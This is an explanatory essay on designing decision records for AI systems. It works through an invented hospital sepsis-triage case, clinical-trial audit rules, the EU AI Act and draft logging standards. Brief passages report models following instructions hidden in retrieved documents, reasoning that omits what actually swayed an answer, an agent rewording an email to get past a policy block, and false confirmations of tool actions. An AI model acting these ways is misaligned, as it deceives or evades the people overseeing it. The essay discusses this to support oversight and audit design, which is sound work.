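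Patients don't always complete electronic diaries more reliably than paper ones. In *Electronic versus paper diaries*, Blondin, Abu-Hasaballah and colleagues (2010) asked 15 patients having radiotherapy for head and neck cancer to keep a paper diary and answer the same questions through an automated telephone system. The patients completed 79.5% of the paper diaries but 66.2% of the calls. Nobody verified when they filled in the paper diaries, so some entries may have been late. But staff collected the diaries every two or three days, and 86% of the answers matched across the two methods, which suggests that patients didn't make up many of them.

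The pattern of missing calls is more worrying than the number. Radiotherapy to the head and neck often causes severe mouth and throat sores, and some of the telephone questions required a spoken answer. Patients took 40 doses of additional pain medication on the 98 days when they completed the diary but not the call, and 2 doses on the 115 days when they completed the call but not the diary. The telephone system seems to have lost data mostly on the days when patients felt worst, so a study that relied on it would have underestimated their pain.

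Blondin and colleagues noticed another possible distortion. Answering "yes" to a question about side effects led to further questions, some of which the patient had to answer aloud, so a patient with a sore mouth had a reason to say "no". Similarly, if a nurse on a hospital ward can accept the tool's score with one click but has to type a paragraph to reject it, the record will probably contain too few disagreements, especially from the busiest nights.

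### Recording the plan before the result

A trial can keep accurate, timely records and still mislead if the researchers choose what to report after they have seen the results. Suppose a drug does nothing, and a trial measures ten independent outcomes, each with a 5% chance of looking significant by luck. The chance that at least one of them looks significant is

1 − 0.95¹⁰ ≈ 0.40

A researcher who can choose which outcome to report after the trial therefore has a 40% chance of finding a success, even if every entry in the data is accurate.

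Trial registration addresses this by having researchers post a trial's main outcome on a public registry, such as ClinicalTrials.gov, which opened in 2000, before the trial starts. When the results come out, anyone can compare the outcome in the article with the one in the registry. The comparison works because the plan is dated and a third party holds it. ICH applies similar thinking inside the trial, where it says the sponsor should define in advance which participants the analysis may exclude, and should justify and report any departure from the planned analysis made after learning who received which treatment.

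Kaplan and Irvin (2015), in *Likelihood of Null Effects of Large NHLBI Clinical Trials Has Increased over Time*, looked for a sign that registration had changed results in 55 large trials of drugs and dietary supplements for cardiovascular disease, all funded by the US National Heart, Lung, and Blood Institute. Seventeen of the 30 trials published before 2000 (57%) found a significant benefit on the main outcome, compared with 2 of the 25 published later (8%). Twelve of the 25 later trials reported a significant benefit on some other cardiovascular measure. Without a registered main outcome, researchers in some of those trials might have presented that measure as their main finding.

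I would be easy to read too much into this.

Registration was not the only thing that changed between the two periods. Ordinary treatment for heart disease improved, for example, which makes it harder for anything new to show a benefit. Kaplan and Irvin could rule out some other explanations, because the share of trials that used a placebo had not changed and industry co-funding did not predict the result. But 55 trials from one funder in one field can't show how much of the drop registration caused. Registration also only lets a reader who checks the registry notice that the reported outcome is different; it doesn't stop anyone from reporting a different one.

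Similarly, before switching on its triage tool, a hospital could register with an outside body the alarm threshold it had chosen and the share of sepsis cases it expected the tool to miss. Reviewers would then have a standard that the hospital had set before this death.

### What inspectors find

Inspection reports give some idea of how the rules work in practice. In *Good Data Governance Practice Updates*, Grandinetti, Rastegar and Fisher (2024) present trial inspection findings on behalf of the American, Canadian and British regulators. The cases were chosen for teaching, so they don't show how common record-keeping problems are.

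In one case the audit trail did not show some types of change, notably deletions. This fault is hard to notice because the trail still lists edits with names and times. A reader would assume that a value with no entry had never changed, or that a value absent from the database had never existed. To find the fault, somebody has to delete a test entry and check whether the deletion appears.

Another database had no fields for some of the data needed to assess the trial's main outcome. Even a perfect audit trail would not have helped, because it records what happens to data after someone enters them.

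A third case concerned blinding, the practice of keeping people unaware of which participants are receiving the drug. The main outcome depended on the judgment of evaluators who were supposed to be blinded, and the trial used three separate databases to keep them blinded. Inspectors found that blinded staff had access to a database that could reveal the treatment, and that people at many sites had switched between unblinded and blinded roles partway through the trial. The regulators could rerun the analysis to see how much the affected participants changed the results, but they could not rule out bias. Records of accounts and permissions can establish who was able to see information, but not whether it influenced anyone's judgment.

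The inspectors also found a trial database that held participants' full dates of birth, hospital numbers and home postcodes, although the participants had consented only to the use of data under a code. The audit trail contained the same details, so the database provider ran scripts to edit it as part of the repair. ICH now allows this kind of edit as an exception, and Bregnhøj, who sat on the group that wrote E6(R3), lists the example among the late additions to the text.

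None of these cases involves proven fraud. A careful fraudster could get past most of the controls, because an audit trail can't show that an entry was false from the start. Reviewers might catch the fraud through patterns, such as readings that vary too little between patients, or by checking entries against a second source, as the diary researchers did.

### Do the rules reward paperwork?

People who work under these rules often complain that they end up producing documents for inspectors instead of good data. In 2003 guidance on the scope of Part 11, the FDA acknowledged concerns that broad readings of the rule were raising costs and discouraging new technology without much benefit to public health. It said it would interpret Part 11 narrowly and would not normally enforce several of its requirements, including the one on audit trails, although other record-keeping rules still applied.

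Grandinetti and colleagues describe a case that illustrates the critics' concern, in which a form was complete but the work it described had not been done properly. Before the final analysis of a trial, staff completed and signed a worksheet on the state of the data. It stated that some queries (questions about doubtful entries) were still open because they were "unresolvable". More than 700 were open. Some concerned side effects and laboratory results that could affect the main outcome, and others concerned whether participants had been eligible. The supporting spreadsheet did not document them as unresolvable, and the sponsor had not approved leaving them open.

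But the case also supports the rules. Inspectors could see that the worksheet and the spreadsheet did not match, and the sponsor then had to assess whether its submitted data were reliable. Without either document, the 700 open queries might never have come up.

Regulators have tried to reduce the incentive to fill in forms for their own sake. Under E6(R3), controls should be proportionate to the risks to participants and to the reliability of the results, and Bregnhøj stresses that the importance of data is "a spectrum, not an either/or tick box". The European Medicines Agency warns that a single signature from the investigator just before the database closes will rarely be enough, and that signing in batches defeats the purpose of the review. The agency also wants organisations to encourage staff to report omissions and mistakes.

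It is less clear whether these rules make trial results more accurate. The diary experiments support time stamps and independent second records. Support for the other rules comes mainly from reasoning and inspectors' experience, which are decent evidence that the problems are real but weaker evidence that the rules are worth their cost.

### Draft rules for AI in drug factories

Drug regulators have begun to extend these ideas to AI, starting with manufacturing. The EU is revising two parts of its manufacturing rules, Annex 11 on computerised systems and the chapter on documentation, and is adding Annex 22 on AI. According to GMP Publishing, the revised Annex 11 would strengthen requirements for audit trails, electronic signatures and supplier oversight. The consultation closed in October 2025. The European Medicines Agency's *The 3-year work plan for the Inspectors Working Group* (2026)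 sets the last quarter of 2026 as the target for sending final texts to the European Commission. On 25 November 2026, Pharmaceutical Online's *How Roche Is Building A Unified Data Governance Launchpad* still described all three as works in progress.

*What Europe's Draft Annex 22 Actually Asks Of Human Oversight Of AI*, a consultant's column in Pharmaceutical Online from the same month, explains the draft, which drew about 1,300 comments and may still change. For uses that directly affect patient safety, product quality or data integrity, the draft would allow only models that don't keep learning and that always give the same output for the same input. It would bar generative AI from those uses. Someone who knows the process would have to set the pass mark before testing begins, and the model would have to do at least as well as the process it replaces. Setting the pass mark in advance resembles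 trial registration, except that the company itself keeps the plan.

The draft also requires evidence of human review. If a company tests a model less thoroughly because a person checks its output, the company must include that person's responsibility in the description of the model's intended use, keep records of the checks, and monitor how consistently the person does them. By this standard, the hospital would need to know how often its nurses reject a score and whether they catch the wrong ones, in addition to having a record of the nurse's click at 02:14.

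The column describes a client's AI tool that classified factory incidents by risk. The quality team approved every classification, and each looked reasonable. A periodic review then found that the tool had always rated one site's incidents medium or low, though some should have been high-risk. The tool had learned from a factory that made sterile products, while this site did packaging, and it rated incidents low or medium when it didn't find words such as "sterile". A reviewer could have read any one of the records, even with a flawless audit trail, and found nothing wrong.

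### Where the comparison with AI holds and where it breaks

Much of what the clinical trial rules require applies to AI decisions with little change. An audit trail for a temperature reading works the same way whether a trial statistician or an AI triage tool uses the reading. The diary results should also apply, because they concern people filling in records after the event, and nurses and engineers can do that as easily as patients.

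The triage tool produces far more records to review than a trial does. If it rescores 400 patients every hour, it produces 9,600 scores a day, or about 3.5 million a year. At two minutes per score, checking them all would take 40 people working eight hours every day. Trials with wearable sensors have a milder version of this problem, and the European Medicines Agency already suggests using software to help review large datasets. For the hospital, the only realistic option is to review samples and search for patterns. As at the packaging site, this would also find errors that checking scores one at a time would miss.

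The lack of a protocol is a deeper problem. A trial protocol specifies which data to collect, who collects them, when and with what tool. The diary researchers could calculate 11% only because they knew there should have been 63 entries. Nobody can do the same for the triage tool unless the hospital has decided how often the tool should run and what each run should record. Otherwise, a reviewer can't tell that a 02:40 score is missing. The hospital could write a protocol for the triage tool, which does one job on a schedule. Writing one for a general-purpose AI agent, which chooses its own steps, would be much harder because nobody knows in advance how many entries there should be.

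Trials also face inspection, and a regulator that doesn't trust the data can refuse to approve the drug. That gives the sponsor a reason to keep good records even in a trial where nothing goes wrong. Most organisations that use AI face no routine inspection of their decision records. The first outsider to read the hospital's triage log may be a reviewer investigating a death, and if the log has never recorded deletions, the hospital may not find out until then.

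## Choosing what to record about each decision

The hospital can write a protocol for its triage tool by first listing the questions a reviewer will ask about a single decision, then choosing the fields needed to answer them.

Suppose the triage tool has two parts. A language model reads the nursing notes and picks out findings such as confusion or shivering. A statistical model then combines those findings with vital signs and test results to produce the probability. The tool also queries the laboratory's computer and fetches the ward's sepsis protocol, which it uses to attach a recommendation to the probability.

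### What the system received

Reviewers will want to know whether the tool had received the reading that showed the patient's fever. They can't determine this from the chart, partly because someone changed the temperature on 6 March. The chart also lists each reading by the time it was taken, so a 01:50 reading appears under 01:50 even if a slow connection delayed its arrival at the tool until 02:20. The record therefore needs the inputs as the tool received them, with the time each measurement was taken and the time it arrived.

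The record should also show which inputs were missing, because statistical models often replace a missing value with a typical one. Suppose the laboratory hasn't yet reported the patient's lactate, a substance in the blood that tends to rise in sepsis, and the tool assumes a normal value. If the record shows only "lactate 1.2", a reviewer will think the laboratory reported a normal result.

For each retrieved document, the record should hold the text or a copy of the exact version, because a linked page may have changed by the time of the review. The saved text shows whether the tool was using the right protocol. It can also show whether something in the document misdirected the tool, since language models sometimes follow instructions buried in text they were only meant to read. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues, 2026) recommends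 labelling every input with its source, such as the operator's instructions, the user's request, a retrieved document or the reply from another program. With those labels, a reviewer can see where a strange instruction came from.

The record should also include the legitimate instructions given to the language model. If the hospital's standing prompt limited the model to reporting findings from the past twelve hours, the model followed its instructions when it left out yesterday's shivering, and the reviewers should talk to whoever wrote the prompt.

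The model's version and settings show which system made the decision. Ojewale and colleagues would link the version to a particular deployment and save the settings that shape its behaviour, including prompt templates, the controls on randomness, and safety filters. Their test for including a technical detail is roughly whether a change in it could explain a change in the outcome. They would also record the stage of the rollout, so that a reviewer can tell whether a disputed decision happened during a limited pilot or in full use.

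### What it did, and with whose authority

A tool call is a request that an AI system sends to another program. The record should include the request and what came back. If the lactate value was missing at 02:14, the laboratory's computer may have returned "pending", which is routine in a hospital, or it may have returned nothing, which is a fault that could affect every patient on the ward.

Permissions matter much more for an agent that can order tests or move patients up a queue than for a tool that only reads charts, because a reviewer has to ask who allowed the agent's action. The login often doesn't show this, because one agent may pass a task to another, which calls a third program under its own account. Tallam notes that existing authorisation software usually reduces such a chain to a single member, typically the most recent caller. In a 2026 industry survey cited by Surapani and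 colleagues, only 28% of organisations could trace agents' actions to a responsible person across all their systems. The record should therefore include the whole chain and what each member was allowed to do at the time.

The record should include the output's probability and define what that probability means. If the tool saves only "routine care", nobody can tell a patient scored at 4% from one scored just below the alarm threshold. A few thousand saved scores would also let the hospital check whether the tool is well calibrated.

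The nurse may have seen something different from what the tool produced. The tool might compute 0.041, display "4%" and not show that it had estimated one of the inputs. A reviewer who reads the full output and assumes the nurse read it too will judge the nurse too harshly. The record should include the screen, as an image or as the data needed to rebuild it, and the choices the screen offered. It should also include what the nurse did, when, under which login, and any reason the nurse gave at the time.

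### The standard in force

Published lists of fields tend to leave out the threshold or standard for judging the output. Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues (2026), in a companion report to this year's Singapore Consensus on AI safety research, advise developers of AI agents to record inputs, tool calls and their parameters, outputs, outcomes and reasoning. Their list does not include the threshold. Surapani and colleagues come closer by including a field for the rule that a request matched and the resulting decision.

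The threshold is easy to leave out of the record because it applies to thousands of decisions. Engineers keep it in a configuration file and don't think of it as part of any one decision. But the threshold can change after a decision is made. Suppose the alarm sounded at 10% in March, and the hospital lowered the threshold to 3% after the death. A reviewer who looks it up 14 months later will find 3%, compare it with the score of 4%, and wrongly conclude that the alarm sounded and somebody ignored it.

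Each entry could include either the threshold itself or a pointer to a dated version of the configuration that nobody overwrites. The record should also show who approved the threshold and how many cases they expected it to miss.

### The record for 02:14

Here is a complete record for the triage case, with invented details.

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Decision | Sepsis score for patient 4471, 3 March, 02:14:09; scheduled hourly run, next due 03:14 |
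| Measurements | Temperature 38.9 °C, taken 01:50, received 01:51; heart rate 104 and blood pressure 112/70, taken 01:48, received 01:49 |
| Missing inputs | Lactate: result pending; tool substituted 1.2 mmol/L, a normal value |
| Text and documents | Nursing notes to 01:55, saved as read; sepsis protocol, version 7 |
| Instructions | Prompt for reading notes, version 12 |
| Model and settings | Note reader 2.4, randomness setting 0.2; scoring model 3.1 |
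| Tool calls | Laboratory query, reply "pending"; protocol query, reply received |
| Permissions | Read-only access to charts and results, through the triage service's account, which the head of clinical systems authorised |
| Output | Probability 0.041 of sepsis within six hours; "routine care" |
| Standard in force | Alarm at 10% or above; the safety committee approved it on 12 January, expecting it to miss 15% of cases |
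| Screen | "4%", "routine care" and the vital signs; no threshold and no mention of the missing lactate |
| Human action | Nurse, under own login, opened the result at 02:14:20 and accepted it at 02:14:52, typing "Alert, drinking. Recheck 04:00" |

Reviewers can see from this record that the tool had data showing the fever. They can also see that it assumed a blood test was normal when no result existed, and that the nurse could not have known this from the screen. The design of the tool and its screen is now the most promising thing to investigate. The nurse planned a recheck at 04:00, so reviewers can separately check whether it happened.

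Now suppose that the hospital kept only this: "02:14:09, patient 4471, triage, 0.04, routine, accepted, ward3".

Every item in that line is true. But the tool would have written the same line if the temperature had never reached it, which would point to a fault in the hospital's network, or if it had received the temperature and given it too little weight, which would point to the vendor. The reviewers can't tell whether 4% meant within six hours or during the whole stay, or how close it was to the alarm threshold. They don't know which version ran, what was on the screen, or which of several nurses sharing the "ward3" login clicked "accept". The line doesn't mention the pending lactate, so nobody will think to ask about it.

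### Running the model again

For most AI systems, keeping a thin record and rerunning the model later won't reliably reproduce the decision. That approach could work for a fixed formula with saved inputs.

The hospital's tool has had two updates since March, so the model may have changed, and a hospital that uses a vendor's model over the internet may be unable to get the old version back. The data have also changed. A rerun on the live chart would use a temperature of 37.9 °C, the current protocol, and the result of the blood test that came back at 03:30, which nobody had at 02:14. Even reviewers trying hard to avoid hindsight could introduce it this way without noticing.

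Even with the same model and inputs, a language model usually picks its words partly at random. Suppose that the note reader, given the same notes, reports shivering in 70% of runs and misses it in the other 30%. The chance that a rerun disagrees with the original is

2 × 0.7 × 0.3 = 0.42

So the rerun would give a different decision from the original 42% of the time, even if nothing was wrong with either. Setting the randomness to zero helps but may not remove the problem, because computers round numbers as they calculate, and a busy server can add them in a different order each time, which can change the result.

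Reviewers can still use reruns to learn things that aren't in the record. If the vendor has kept the March version, they can run it on the saved inputs with the lactate changed from 1.2 to 4 and see whether the score crosses 10%. They can also run the note reader a hundred times to learn how often it misses shivering. Both are experiments on the tool that start from the recorded inputs.

### The model's written reasoning

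Many language models write out a chain of reasoning before they answer. Suppose the note reader wrote, "Shivering recorded at 23:00, probably due to room temperature; omit." That text is worth keeping because it dates from before the outcome, confirms that the note reached the model, and gives the reviewers something specific to test.

It is much weaker evidence of why the model left the shivering out. *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (Anthropic, 2025) tested models on multiple-choice questions with and without a planted hint about the answer. When the hint changed a model's answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned it in its reasoning only 25% of the time, and DeepSeek R1 39%. Someone who had only the written reasoning would usually have missed the hint's effect.

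The problem seems to be rarer when nobody plants a hint. *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful*, also from 2025, describes a test with paired questions, such as whether X is larger than Y and whether Y is larger than X. Models sometimes gave contradictory answers with a plausible argument for each. The rate was 13% for GPT-4o-mini and 0.04% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet when it reasoned at length. Vendors have since replaced these models, so the rates for current ones may be quite different. The test also detects only contradictions, so a model consistently swayed by the same unmentioned factor would pass.

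Dai and colleagues showed that recording software can insert sentences without breaking the seal, so the text in the file may not be the model's own. Some vendors return only a summary of the model's reasoning, which the record should label as a summary.

Two other works from 2026 describe limits on what any record can show about causes. Ojewale and colleagues say their own proposal establishes the order of events without showing that one caused another. Similarly, Surapani and colleagues say a digital signature can prove which key approved a task, but not that the person intended the particular action the model then took.

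An explanation requested afterwards is weaker still. If a reviewer asks the tool in May of the following year why it gave 4%, the model has no memory of that night. It writes a new answer from whatever the reviewer has supplied, possibly including the fact that the patient died. The answer may contain a good idea about what went wrong, as an outside expert's might. The hospital should file it as a new statement, separately from the 02:14 record, with its own date and the question that prompted it.

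### What the AI Act requires

The law settles few of these choices. Article 12 of the EU's AI Act requires that high-risk systems "technically allow for the automatic recording of events (logs)" over their lifetime. According to *EU AI Act* (2025), a summary by the German engineering association VDE, the logs should help to identify emerging risks or major changes to the system, let the provider monitor it after sale, and let the deployer, here the hospital, monitor it in use.

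Article 12 lists minimum log fields for only one kind of system, remote biometric identification, such as searching a crowd for a wanted person's face. Those logs must cover the start and end of each use, the database searched, the input data that led to a match, and the people who verified the result. Article 12 has no such list for a triage tool, and it doesn't expressly require the tool's provider to log the threshold or what the nurse saw.

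Article 12 requires that the system be able to write logs automatically, but it doesn't mention integrity or require that anyone be able to detect later changes to the logs. Bengio and colleagues describe regulators as converging on records that are automatic, tamper-evident and comprehensive, but the text of Article 12 directly supports only automatic recording. The Act's separate cybersecurity article deals with outsiders who attack a system, so it is a poor fit for a hospital employee who edits a log with a valid password.

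The requirement has not yet taken effect for high-risk systems. *AI Act* (2025), a timeline from the European Parliament's research service updated in October 2026, gives 2028 as the year the amended Act takes full effect. Under the amending law, Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, the rules apply from 2 December 2027 to stand-alone high-risk systems, such as software that ranks job applicants, and from 2 August 2028 to AI built into products already covered by EU safety law. The triage tool could fall under either date, because the Act lists emergency patient triage as a high-risk use and EU law may also treat the software as a medical device.

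Some systems in the listed fields are exempt from the high-risk category. As Surapani and colleagues explain, the exemption covers narrow procedural or preparatory tasks that don't materially influence a decision, and it never covers systems that profile people. A vendor would struggle to claim it for a score used to decide who gets routine care.

### The two draft standards

Article 12 leaves the details to technical standards, and standards bodies are still working on the two that matter most. ISO/IEC 24970 is an international standard on logging in AI systems. prEN 18229-1 is a European standard that builds on it and links it to the Act. Smith (2026), in *Two standards, one architecture*, describes this division as deliberate, with the international standard laying the technical groundwork and the European one fitting it to the regulation.

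The draft international standard *prEN ISO/IEC 24970* (CEN-CENELEC, 2025) groups the events that trigger a log entry under operation, automated monitoring and human oversight. These events include software errors, unusual inputs, possible attacks, signs of drift in the model's performance, and users' requests and their outcomes. Providers choose which events to log according to risk, and they must explain and justify their criteria in the technical documentation. They must also justify the accuracy of any time stamps and specify what happens when the log runs out of memory.

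In the triage case, whether the decision is logged depends heavily on those criteria. At 02:14 there was no error, attack or strange input, so the decision would reach the log only if the provider treated an ordinary score as a relevant event. VDE's list of information to log also leans towards faults, with much of it given to error codes, retries and recovery steps. A log designed around faults could omit a confident mistake that triggered no error. The reviewers could at least ask for the provider's documented reason for not logging routine scores.

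The European draft, CEN-CENELEC's *prEN 18229-1*, defines an "event" to include an expected change that fails to occur. If the tool should run every hour and the 03:14 run doesn't happen, the missed run can have its own entry. This partly solves the problem of the missing score, provided that the part of the system that detects the absence is still working.

The draft defines traceability under Article 12 more narrowly than a hospital review needs. It means that an authority or the provider can reconstruct enough from the logs to verify that the system matched the version on the market and stayed within its intended purpose. The tool could have met both conditions at 02:14 and still produced a bad score. The definition doesn't mention the patient's family or anyone else trying to judge a single decision.

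Both drafts cover log integrity, but loosely. Under the international draft, an organisation must identify its own requirements for protecting the integrity and confidentiality of logs, and logging "can" include checks for tampering. The European draft has a clause on log protection, but it defines integrity as "accuracy and completeness". Somebody could alter a log without leaving a trace and claim that it was still accurate and complete.

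Neither standard was final when Smith wrote in June 2026. The international one had just reached its final draft. The project page *Artificial intelligence* from DIN, the German standards body, and the standards repository entry *Artificial intelligence* from StandICT.eu both list it at that stage. The European one went out to national standards bodies for comment on 28 May 2026, about 15 months late. Its catalogue entry gives 30 May 2027 as the planned publication date, and the European edition of ISO/IEC 24970 should follow two weeks later.

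After a standard is published, the European Commission reviews it and, if satisfied, lists it in the EU's Official Journal, according to the Commission's *General FAQ*. A company that follows a listed standard is then presumed to comply with the corresponding part of the Act. If the European standard appears on schedule, the Commission will have about six months to review it before the first deadline.

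To save time, the standards bodies have allowed some AI standards to skip their final vote if the comment stage goes well. CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025) says that comments from that stage would then be left for the next version. A comment made this summer that the logging standard should cover thresholds might therefore be right and still not change the first edition. A companion standard on quality management has completed the process, and came into force on 14 October 2026, according to Digital Policy Alert.

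### Recording everything or recording by risk

Because the law settles so little, a hospital could simply record everything. Bengio and colleagues come fairly close to recommending this for AI agents. The reasoning they want captured includes how the agent broke down its goal, which plans it rejected, and how retrieved information influenced it. They also want users to be able to inspect what an agent did for them.

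Ojewale and colleagues cover a longer period but store less about each decision. Their audit trail begins with the choice of a model and its training data and continues through testing, approval, release and repair. It records each approval or waiver as a separate event, with an owner, a reason and any conditions. For individual uses of the model, they prefer metadata to raw text. Their demonstration software saves a hash of each request and response, with an optional short preview.

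Relying on hashes alone would seriously weaken the sepsis review. A hash can confirm that a saved copy of the inputs is genuine, but it can't recover a lost temperature reading. The Singapore list would preserve the reading but not the committee's approval of the 10% threshold. The hospital needs both the detailed inputs from the Singapore list and the approvals from Ojewale and colleagues' approach. The two can be combined, because Ojewale and colleagues allow for links to fuller logs under tighter access.

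Storage space is a weak reason not to keep the inputs. If a complete text record takes 20 kilobytes, the triage tool's 3.5 million scores a year take up 70 gigabytes, which fits on a cheap memory stick. Adding a 500-kilobyte screen image to each record would bring the total to about 1.8 terabytes, a modest amount for a hospital. Agents that read long documents at every step produce far more data, although the system can store each document once and refer to it in later records. According to the international draft standard, logging also adds complexity and can slow the AI system down.

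Privacy is a stronger objection. A full set of records duplicates the ward's medical charts and adds details of the nurses' behaviour. Surapani and colleagues call such logs a high-value target for attackers and suggest encrypting selected fields and limiting access by purpose. Ojewale and colleagues warn against using the logs to justify surveillance of workers. The 32 seconds between opening the score and accepting it could help reviewers understand what happened that night. But a manager could use the same field to rank nurses by speed, and the slow ones would then learn to click faster.

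Large records are also hard to use. A reviewer who receives 400 pages about one decision may overlook the line about the lactate. Ojewale and colleagues accept that systems generating millions of records will need software to summarise them and flag anomalies. A short main record that links to the longer material would also help.

The usual compromise is to record more when more is at stake. Surapani and colleagues suggest full capture for high-risk actions and summaries for the rest, and the draft standards also rely on risk. This is sensible, but much depends on who or what judges the risk. If the hospital keeps full records only for patients whom the tool rates as high-risk, it will have detailed records of the alarms but only a brief entry for a patient who scored 4% and died. The tool's worst mistakes are low ratings for patients who are in danger, and this rule would discard the evidence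 about those patients. The level of recording should depend on how much harm a wrong answer could do, whatever the answer was.

Random sampling doesn't solve this either. Keeping full records for 1% of scores would give the hospital about 35,000 a year, enough to measure how well the tool performs overall. But there would be a 99% chance that this patient's score had only a thin record.

For a tool like this one, it is probably better to keep the small fields for every decision: the measurements, the gaps, the versions, the threshold, the output and the nurse's response. The hospital can save bulkier or more intrusive material, such as screen images and long reasoning, only for a sample of decisions and for any that somebody questions soon afterward. Since most screens come from a template, the template's version and the saved data would usually be enough to rebuild what the nurse saw.

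The first list of fields will still have gaps. The introduction to the international draft acknowledges that developers can't fully know what is important to log until a system is running, and the European draft has a clause on continually reassessing which events to log. The hospital could start looking for gaps before anyone dies, by picking a few ordinary scores each month and asking someone who wasn't on the ward to explain them from the record alone.

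## Writing the record at the time of the decision

Something has to fill in the record's fields at 02:14, before anyone knows how the patient will do. The AI system, the software around it, or a separate gateway between the AI and everything else could do this, but each would miss different things.

### Who or what writes the record

The triage tool's language model could end each run with a line such as "Read notes to 01:55, scored 4%, advised routine care." This is easy to set up, but the model can only record what reached it. It can't reliably record what the nurse's screen showed, and if it crashes, it can't record the crash.

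A model can also be wrong about its own actions. *Do Tool Calls Execute as Intended?* (2026) describes tests in which the command that ran was sometimes different from the one the model issued. Two models, both now old, encountered one such fault in 26 test episodes, 5 of which ended in a false confirmation. Conversely, *Verified Tool Calls Improve LLM Agent Reliability Under Non-Atomic Failures* (2026) covers tools that carry out an action but return an error or no answer, which can make the agent's final report wrong.

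The harness, the software around the model, is better placed to write the record because it assembles the model's input and starts every tool, so it can save the exact text and the time. It mostly omits events its programmers didn't think of. According to *Auditable Agents*, retries, fallbacks, approvals and handoffs between agents are often missing. In one of its examples, a policy check blocks an agent's email, the agent rewrites it, and a person approves the second version. If the record contains only the email that went out, a reviewer can't tell whether the agent was working normally or getting around a block.

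*Anatomy of an Agent Harness* (Joshi, 2026) turns 30 design decisions into a checklist and applies it to Joshi's own harness. Eleven items held, 14 failed and 5 went untested. In one failure, a person stopped the agent during a 30-second command. The harness immediately returned "aborted before completion", but in all three trials the command ran to the end and took effect. Dai and colleagues also showed that whoever controls the harness can make it write false statements.

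A gateway is a separate server that every request from the AI to another system must pass through. A different team can run it, so a bug in the harness needn't affect the gateway's log. But the log misses any request that takes another route. *AEGIS* (Yuan, Su and Zhao, 2026) describes a gateway that holds each tool call until it has decided whether to allow it. It doesn't intercept calls made outside the client software that AEGIS modifies. If a hospital technician had left an old direct link from the triage tool to the laboratory, the gateway's log would omit queries sent over that link but still look complete.

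Gateways can also fail to check some of the data that passes through them. According to API7's documentation, its gateway doesn't check the content of uploaded or downloaded files, and the usage entry for a file doesn't show that the check was skipped. A reader could take the empty field to mean that the check found nothing. The Agentic AI Foundation describes a gateway that may apply its rules to only the first part of a large request, which could easily happen with a long patient chart. No gateway records what the nurse saw unless the screen's data also passes through it.

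The hospital should probably have the harness write the main record and use the gateway's log as an independent count. *Mandato* (2026) proposes measuring how complete the log is by deliberately restarting the gateway and cutting its connections, then calculating what share of the calls that reached the other systems have a matching log entry. It sets a target of 100% and treats any gap as a defect, but the test is still a plan and has no results yet.

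### Write first, then act

Suppose the hospital lets the tool page the on-call doctor when a score is high. The safe order is for the harness to record that it is about to send the page, wait until storage confirms the entry, send the page, and then record the result. *L3M* (2026) describes a system for running agents that works this way, storing its records before anything they authorise leaves the program. At 02:14 the tool's only action was to show the nurse a score, so the record of the 4% should have been in storage before the number appeared on the screen.

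The order matters if something crashes.

| When the crash comes | What the log contains | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Before storage confirms the intention | No complete entry | No page went out |
| After confirmation, before sending | Intention, no result | No page went out |
| After sending, before storing the result | Intention, no result | The page went out |
| After storing the result | Intention and result | The page went out |

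The two crashes in the middle leave identical logs. *Agent libOS* (2026) sets the rule that a missing response, a timeout or a dead process is never evidence that nothing ran. Joshi proposes that the harness fill the gap with a placeholder result, "outcome unknown, check before repeating". Here the check means asking the paging system whether it received a page with that identification number. A second page would only annoy the doctor, but repeating a drug order without checking could give a patient a double dose.

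If the harness acted first and logged the action afterwards, a crash in between would leave a page with no log entry. That is worse for a reviewer than a logged intention with no result, which the reviewer at least knows to investigate.

Xu (2026), in *Idempotency Is Not Recovery*, deliberately crashed a test system and compared its log with a separate record of what had happened. The full version of the system recorded each intended action before taking it and, after a restart, queried the target system to find out what had happened. It determined the outcome for all 100 crashes that came between the action and the storing of its result. When Xu disabled the query, all 100 outcomes stayed unclear, although no action ran twice. Simpler versions, which kept no durable record of intended actions and had no protection against repeats, repeated the action in 117 of 200 trials.

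Xu built both the system and its targets, and the trials reused 24 invented cases, so 100 out of 100 is weaker evidence than it sounds. The results still fit the table. A reviewer can use an intention entry to see where to look, but can get the answer only from the other system.

### How long a safe write takes

"Storage confirms the entry" can mean either that the operating system has accepted the entry or that the entry is on the disk. When a program writes to a file, the operating system usually holds the data in memory and copies them to the disk a little later. Joshi's harness waits only for the operating system to accept the entry, so the entry survives if the program crashes but may be lost if the power fails. Forcing the entry onto the disk protects it in both cases but takes longer.

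*The Acknowledgment Point Is the System* (Beshane, 2026) measured the difference. Its prototype checks a request against a rule, numbers the decision, adds it to a log and returns a signed receipt stating whether the entry has reached the disk. The figures below come from one computer with an Apple M4 Pro chip, running four tasks at once.

| What the prototype does before it answers | Median delay | Decisions per second |
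|---|---|---|
| Checks the rule and keeps no record | 0.0009 ms | about 1.7 million |
| Also signs an entry and hands it to the operating system | 0.14 ms | about 27,000 |
| Also forces the entry onto the disk | 16.0 ms | about 242 |

Forcing each entry to disk makes the median delay about 113 times longer than handing it to the operating system. The prototype writes entries one at a time to keep them in order, so adding tasks only lengthens the queue. The delay rose from about 4 ms with one task to 32 ms with eight, while the number of decisions per second barely changed.

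The test ran on one machine with no network and used a single text-matching rule in place of an AI model. The prototype doesn't verify the times that other programs supply. An earlier paper on the same project reported performance that the released software didn't reproduce, so Beshane rebuilt the system.

*Auditable Agents* gives a lower figure from AEGIS, which took a median of 8.3 ms to check each call and produce a tamper-evident record. Over 1,000 consecutive calls on a local installation, 95% took less than 14.7 ms. AEGIS also blocked all 48 attacks in a set its designers put together, and wrongly flagged 6 of 500 harmless calls.

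Yuan and colleagues list the steps they timed in AEGIS as extracting the text, the trip to the gateway and back, classifying the call and applying the rules. The list doesn't include forcing a record onto the disk, so the timings don't show that AEGIS stores records twice as fast as Beshane's prototype. They tested blocking, delay and false alarms, but not whether a record survives a crash. *Auditable Agents* acknowledges that its evidence comes from its authors' own tools and that it never carried out a complete audit of a single deployed system.

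*Governed MCP* (2026) reports 0.73 microseconds per log entry, but only for entries written to memory. It puts the time to write each decision to permanent storage at about 1 ms, and its design leaves out that step because of the delay.

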